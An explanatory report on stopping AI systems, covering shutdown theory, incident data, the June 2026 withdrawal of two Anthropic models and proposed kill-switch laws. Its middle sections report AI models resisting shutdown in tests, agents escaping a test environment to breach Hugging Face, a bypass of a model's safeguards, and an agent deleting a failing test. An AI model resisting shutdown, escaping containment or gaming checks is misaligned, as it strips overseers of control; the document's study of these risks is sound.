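A larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, she errs 12 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10, but only about twice in a billion decisions when they are 100. This model describes emergencies poorly. The stakes were very high at Three Mile Island, but the operators cut back the cooling because they had misjudged the reactor's condition.

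A robot should not always defer to people. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off-switch. Designers also cannot just make every robot very uncertain about what people want, because that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model assumes that the robot can learn what a person wants only from that person's decision. If the robot could learn this another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, getting the information and then deciding for itself.

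### Thornley's shutdown problem

The off-switch game assumes that engineers can build a robot whose aim is to benefit people. Thornley thinks this could be difficult, because human preferences are complex and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train. He therefore asks for an agent that people can stop even if its goals are wrong. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

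Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. When he writes that an agent "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did. In plain words, the theorems are:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
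- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a higher cost.

To illustrate the third theorem, suppose an agent would lose 100 points if it were shut down ten steps from now. If it values each step at half the one before, it would give up only 0.1 points today to prevent the shutdown. At 90 per cent of the one before, it would give up 35 points, and at 99 per cent it would give up 90. Designers want an agent that carries out long projects to be patient, but patience also gives it more reason to interfere with the button.

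Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a designer can look for a condition that a safe agent could violate. Thornley's work led to a proposal to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In a ten-step run, such an agent might prefer collecting three coins to collecting two, but it would have no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of twenty. It would then have no reason to prolong its run by preventing a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes tests in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in simple grid puzzles. The agents chose almost at random between short and long runs and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

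Thorstad objects that this imposes a "safety tax". Suppose an agent can collect one coin before its scheduled shutdown, or ten if it presses a button that delays the shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects ten, while an agent with the new training presses it half the time and averages 5.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer run could offer any number of coins. But the agent loses coins only because it does not reliably delay its own shutdown, which is the behavior the designers wanted. If people want the longer run, they can postpone the shutdown themselves. A more serious problem is that success in grid puzzles is weak evidence about agents that use language and tools.

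Thorstad also challenges the first theorem. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only if the agent gives enough weight to what people want.

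Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks its proponents need to show why agents would give human wishes so little weight. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents with many possible goals, arguing that what would happen under most of those goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. These are reasonable objections to a prediction of catastrophe. But an engineer who designs an emergency stop has a different burden of proof, since nobody should approve a stop just because no one has shown that it would fail.

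### Giving the stop command priority

Designers could also make an agent lose points for disobeying a stop command. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a preprint by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues (2025) that no finite penalty can guarantee obedience. If the penalty is a million points, an agent that expects to gain two million by carrying on will still disobey, and so will one that expects to gain 20,000 and estimates only a 1 per cent chance of losing the points.

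Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the stop command must take absolute priority, so that the agent considers its other goals only when choosing among options that obey the command. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system similarly ranked "do no harm" first. Benavoli and colleagues' solution also requires that the agent's surroundings can tolerate the stop, so the designer still has to provide a safe state.

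Conitzer (2026) proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. An agent too weak to achieve this does its assigned work, which is its secondary goal. An agent capable of defeating its containment would shut itself down. Perez points out that this protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer also deliberately breaks Thornley's rule that an agent should not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. An agent too weak to switch itself off might misbehave so that people do it.

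### Evidence from tests and incidents

In laboratory tests, some leading AI models have resisted shutdown in most runs. But Thorstad notes that the most comprehensive study used a single harmless task, and that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models that another team tested. Perez reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing its source.

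If an agent in a shutdown test cannot check who sent the request, a refusal is hard to interpret, because the agent should ignore requests from people with no authority over it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests in which the agent can verify a signature on the request. Agents can also obey too readily. Perez cites one that shut itself down and deleted its files when a stranger posing as its owner told it to.

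### Perez's study of AI incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. He took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every case without access to each other's answers. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213:

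| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop: the means existed, but not the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| No stop: the technology was missing | 126 |
| A company or other private body stopped the system | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
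| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80 per cent. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually technology for physical harms (51 of 64 cases) and legal or institutional authority for informational harms, such as deepfakes and defamation (236 of 286).

The database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often off-switches fail. The line between a stop and no stop is also unclear. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe crash as a stop, but he does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete.

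The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases. Judging by Perez's statistics, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent, because most cases involved no stop. The models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to all the cases. Two language models can also make the same mistake, as identical flight computers can. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed five.

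The division between missing authority and missing technology is even less reliable. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it, and he did not plan the comparison between types of harm in advance. His coding rules also classed platform-spread deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, so the result for informational harms partly reflects that rule. Of the 51 physical-harm cases that lacked technology, only 24 involved vehicles or robots, while 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly related to self-harm or medical advice. It is plausible that vehicles and robots often lack a technical means of being stopped, but the finding rests on few cases.

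Perez classes only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Both can be explained without a goal of avoiding shutdown. Deliberate resistance is therefore very rare in the public record, though most of that record covers systems that could do little on their own.

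### Copies and launched actions

Even an agent that obeys every stop command can be hard to stop completely. Perez points out that its developer, the business using it and the cloud provider can each stop only part of the system. *Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown mathematically and requires any subagents to shut down too. If staff end only the original agent's process, its subagents keep working, and any tasks it has scheduled or payments it has ordered still go ahead.

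Stopping copies one at a time works badly when there are many. If staff find and stop each copy with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all *n* copies is

*P = qⁿ*

If *q* is 99 per cent, staff have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten copies when there are ten, but only a 37 per cent chance of stopping all 100 when there are 100. With 1,200 copies, roughly the number of agents in the OpenAI incident, they would miss 12 on average.

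It is better to cut off something that every copy of the AI system needs, such as a shared proxy that adds the credentials to their requests, because this disables all the copies at once. This deliberately uses common-cause failure, which engineers usually try to avoid. It helps only if the copies cannot get access another way.

Perez compares handling an agent's unfinished work to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to bring the process to a safe state in a set order. Staff can handle that work reliably only if a separate system has recorded the agent's scheduled tasks and the instructions it has sent, because the agent's own account may be incomplete or false.

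## Who may order an AI system stopped

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown.

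### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code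 showing how to exploit one of them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to force a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

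Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could reproduce the exploit, a result in which it had an obvious interest. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen the Amazon report, also thought the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and the letter contained no technical evidence that outsiders could compare with her view.

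On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in return the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses.

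Lutnick had used export law, which Congress wrote mainly to control goods and technology leaving the country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

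The procedure was unclear as well. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked what evidence the department had, what would persuade it to restore access and who would decide. In July the head of the department's export bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

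Hundreds of millions of people lost access under the directive, a much wider effect than its wording required. To stop only part of a service, a government needs the company to have already built a control for that part.

### The law in Europe and South Korea

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, software that helps run critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as lifts.

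The Act is in force, but this duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 leaves a good deal to the designer. It requires the stop only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", sets no time limit, and does not define a safe state. A lift's safe state might be standing still at a floor with the doors open. But if an employer stops a program that ranks job applicants, the people it has already rejected stay rejected until somebody reviews their cases.

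The article gives the people who oversee a particular system the means to stop it, and a separate provision requires the organisation using the system to give them the necessary training and authority. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system from the market. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or recall the model and can fine a provider that refuses.

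South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI and lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of the Act. This power would therefore not cover a system that causes harm without breaking the Act. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would hardly deter a large company.

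### The AI Kill Switch Act

American bills propose much larger fines. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. The sponsor's text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

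Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, suspend particular accounts, end all user access and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that there would be no button in a government building, because the company would carry out any order itself. The procedure would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
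2. The Secretary orders a response in proportion to the incident, which may be a full shutdown.
3. The company acts "as soon as practicable", preserves the model and its records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied.
4. Officials check this, for example by inspecting the site.
5. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

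Covered incidents include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system takes in over $20 million a day, so it could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene.

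The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense for laboratory tests of whether a model resists shutdown, since otherwise every successful test would count as an emergency. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the incident would probably not trigger the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes another gap, since the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and one of the models involved was unreleased.

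The department could widen its definitions of covered companies and systems each year, but the bill does not let it do the same for the definition of an incident. Congress could amend the bill so that the exclusion ends as soon as a test affects computers outside the test environment.

### Rival bills and their prospects

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants AI companies to decide when to use a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have one, but would not let the government activate it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to A News, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy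 refused because another study could cause delay.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary give an emergency order only after an incident, although some incidents, such as a model tampering with its monitor, might be early warnings.

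None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and any bill not enacted expires when this Congress ends in early January. Lieu wanted a vote before then. If he doesn't get one, he can reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when his party will control the House and he will be a member of its leadership.

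*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the AI industry. The Democrats' new majorities are at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need Republican support, and a bill with sponsors from both parties has a better chance of getting it.

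In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down fully. The bill defined large models as those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by size rather than use, which could create a false sense of security about smaller ones. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to maintain an off-switch.

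### Arguments about a legal power to stop AI

Supporters of these bills want to guarantee at least some ability to act in an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A company that waits until an emergency to work out how to stop its system may end up like Knight Capital, whose staff searched for the fault while the losses grew.

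Anthropic withdrew two models soon after receiving a letter because the government had threatened penalties, so the withdrawal does not show that large AI companies already have this ability. A company that loses revenue with every hour of a shutdown has a reason to wait for more evidence. Perez's incident data, though weak on this point, suggest that a lack of authority is a more common problem than a lack of technology.

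Paul's question about prescriptions raises a more serious difficulty, because a hospital's software may run on a covered model even if the hospital is far too small for the bill to cover. If many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same model, a shutdown would be a common-cause failure for all of them. Lieu's bill would have the department consider this risk, and suggests milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving services to an earlier version. These would help only if customers had already tested their services on the earlier version. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its customers had something to switch to.

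Officials might also misuse the power. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when the Commerce Department sent its letter. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a contract negotiation failed. The lack of published evidence for the directive made retaliation hard to rule out, though the dispute does not prove it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

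Supporters can answer that the government used an export law because it had no better one, so rejecting a dedicated law leaves officials with a power that has fewer limits. This is a good argument for a law, but Lieu's bill needs tighter limits. The first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, an appeal left unanswered for five days counts as refused, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a failing test and the agent deletes the test, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. A narrower definition, faster court review and an expiry date on each order would make misuse harder without delaying the initial stop.

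Finally, a national law cannot stop every copy of a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Lieu's bill covers companies that provide a model through a hosted or similar service, so it may not apply to a company that only publishes weights. Stopping a model in one country may also lead users to switch to models from other countries. Critics of the June directive said it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, and according to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

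The best reply is that a stop can be useful without reaching every copy. When one company's agents are attacking a network from its own servers, that company can end the attack regardless of what models other people are running. The objection is much stronger when the danger comes from a capability that anyone can download, because an order against one company then mainly inconveniences its customers.

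### What a grounding order adds

Aviation regulators have long had the power to ground a whole fleet. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency order that barred American airlines from flying the aircraft and everyone else from flying it in American airspace. US law let the agency act at once and gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to challenge the order in court. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and airlines could get permits for flights without passengers, such as moving an aircraft into storage.

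The agency said publicly that it acted because evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking of the flight path suggested that the two accidents might share a cause. It did not wait for proof, but it still acted later than China and the European Union. In August 2020 it published proposed conditions for the aircraft's return and invited comments. That November it lifted the order and issued a directive requiring new flight control software, changes to some wiring, revised crew procedures, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a flight without passengers for each aircraft.

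The table compares this procedure with the two American approaches to AI:

| | 737 MAX order | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Possible shared cause of two crashes, given in public | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, given in a private letter | A covered incident, reported to Congress |
| What could continue | Flights already in the air, and permitted flights without passengers | Use by US nationals on paper, but by nobody in practice | Depends on the order |
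| Conditions for return | Published in draft, then made final | Negotiated with the company | None in the bill |
| Time until lifted | 20 months | 18 days | No limit in the bill |

Lieu's bill has a weakness in that it does not set conditions for returning a stopped system to service. A company that had fixed the fault would not know what evidence to produce, and an official under public pressure might find it easier to leave the order in place. Congress could require each order to state the suspected fault and the tests the company must pass before restarting the system.

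Aviation also has advantages that a new AI law would not create by itself. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, so it already had technical information about the design and employed engineers who could assess a repair. It also regulated the airlines. A grounded aircraft, unlike software, cannot be copied quickly. Foreign regulators made their own decisions about the MAX, and Europe's regulator did not let it return to service until January 2021.

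Even in aviation, a government grounding order protects passengers on later flights but comes too late to help a crew already in trouble. An official who had to consult two other departments could not have stopped Knight Capital's trading router during the 45 minutes it malfunctioned. The staff who run an AI system therefore need the authority to stop it without waiting for a government order.
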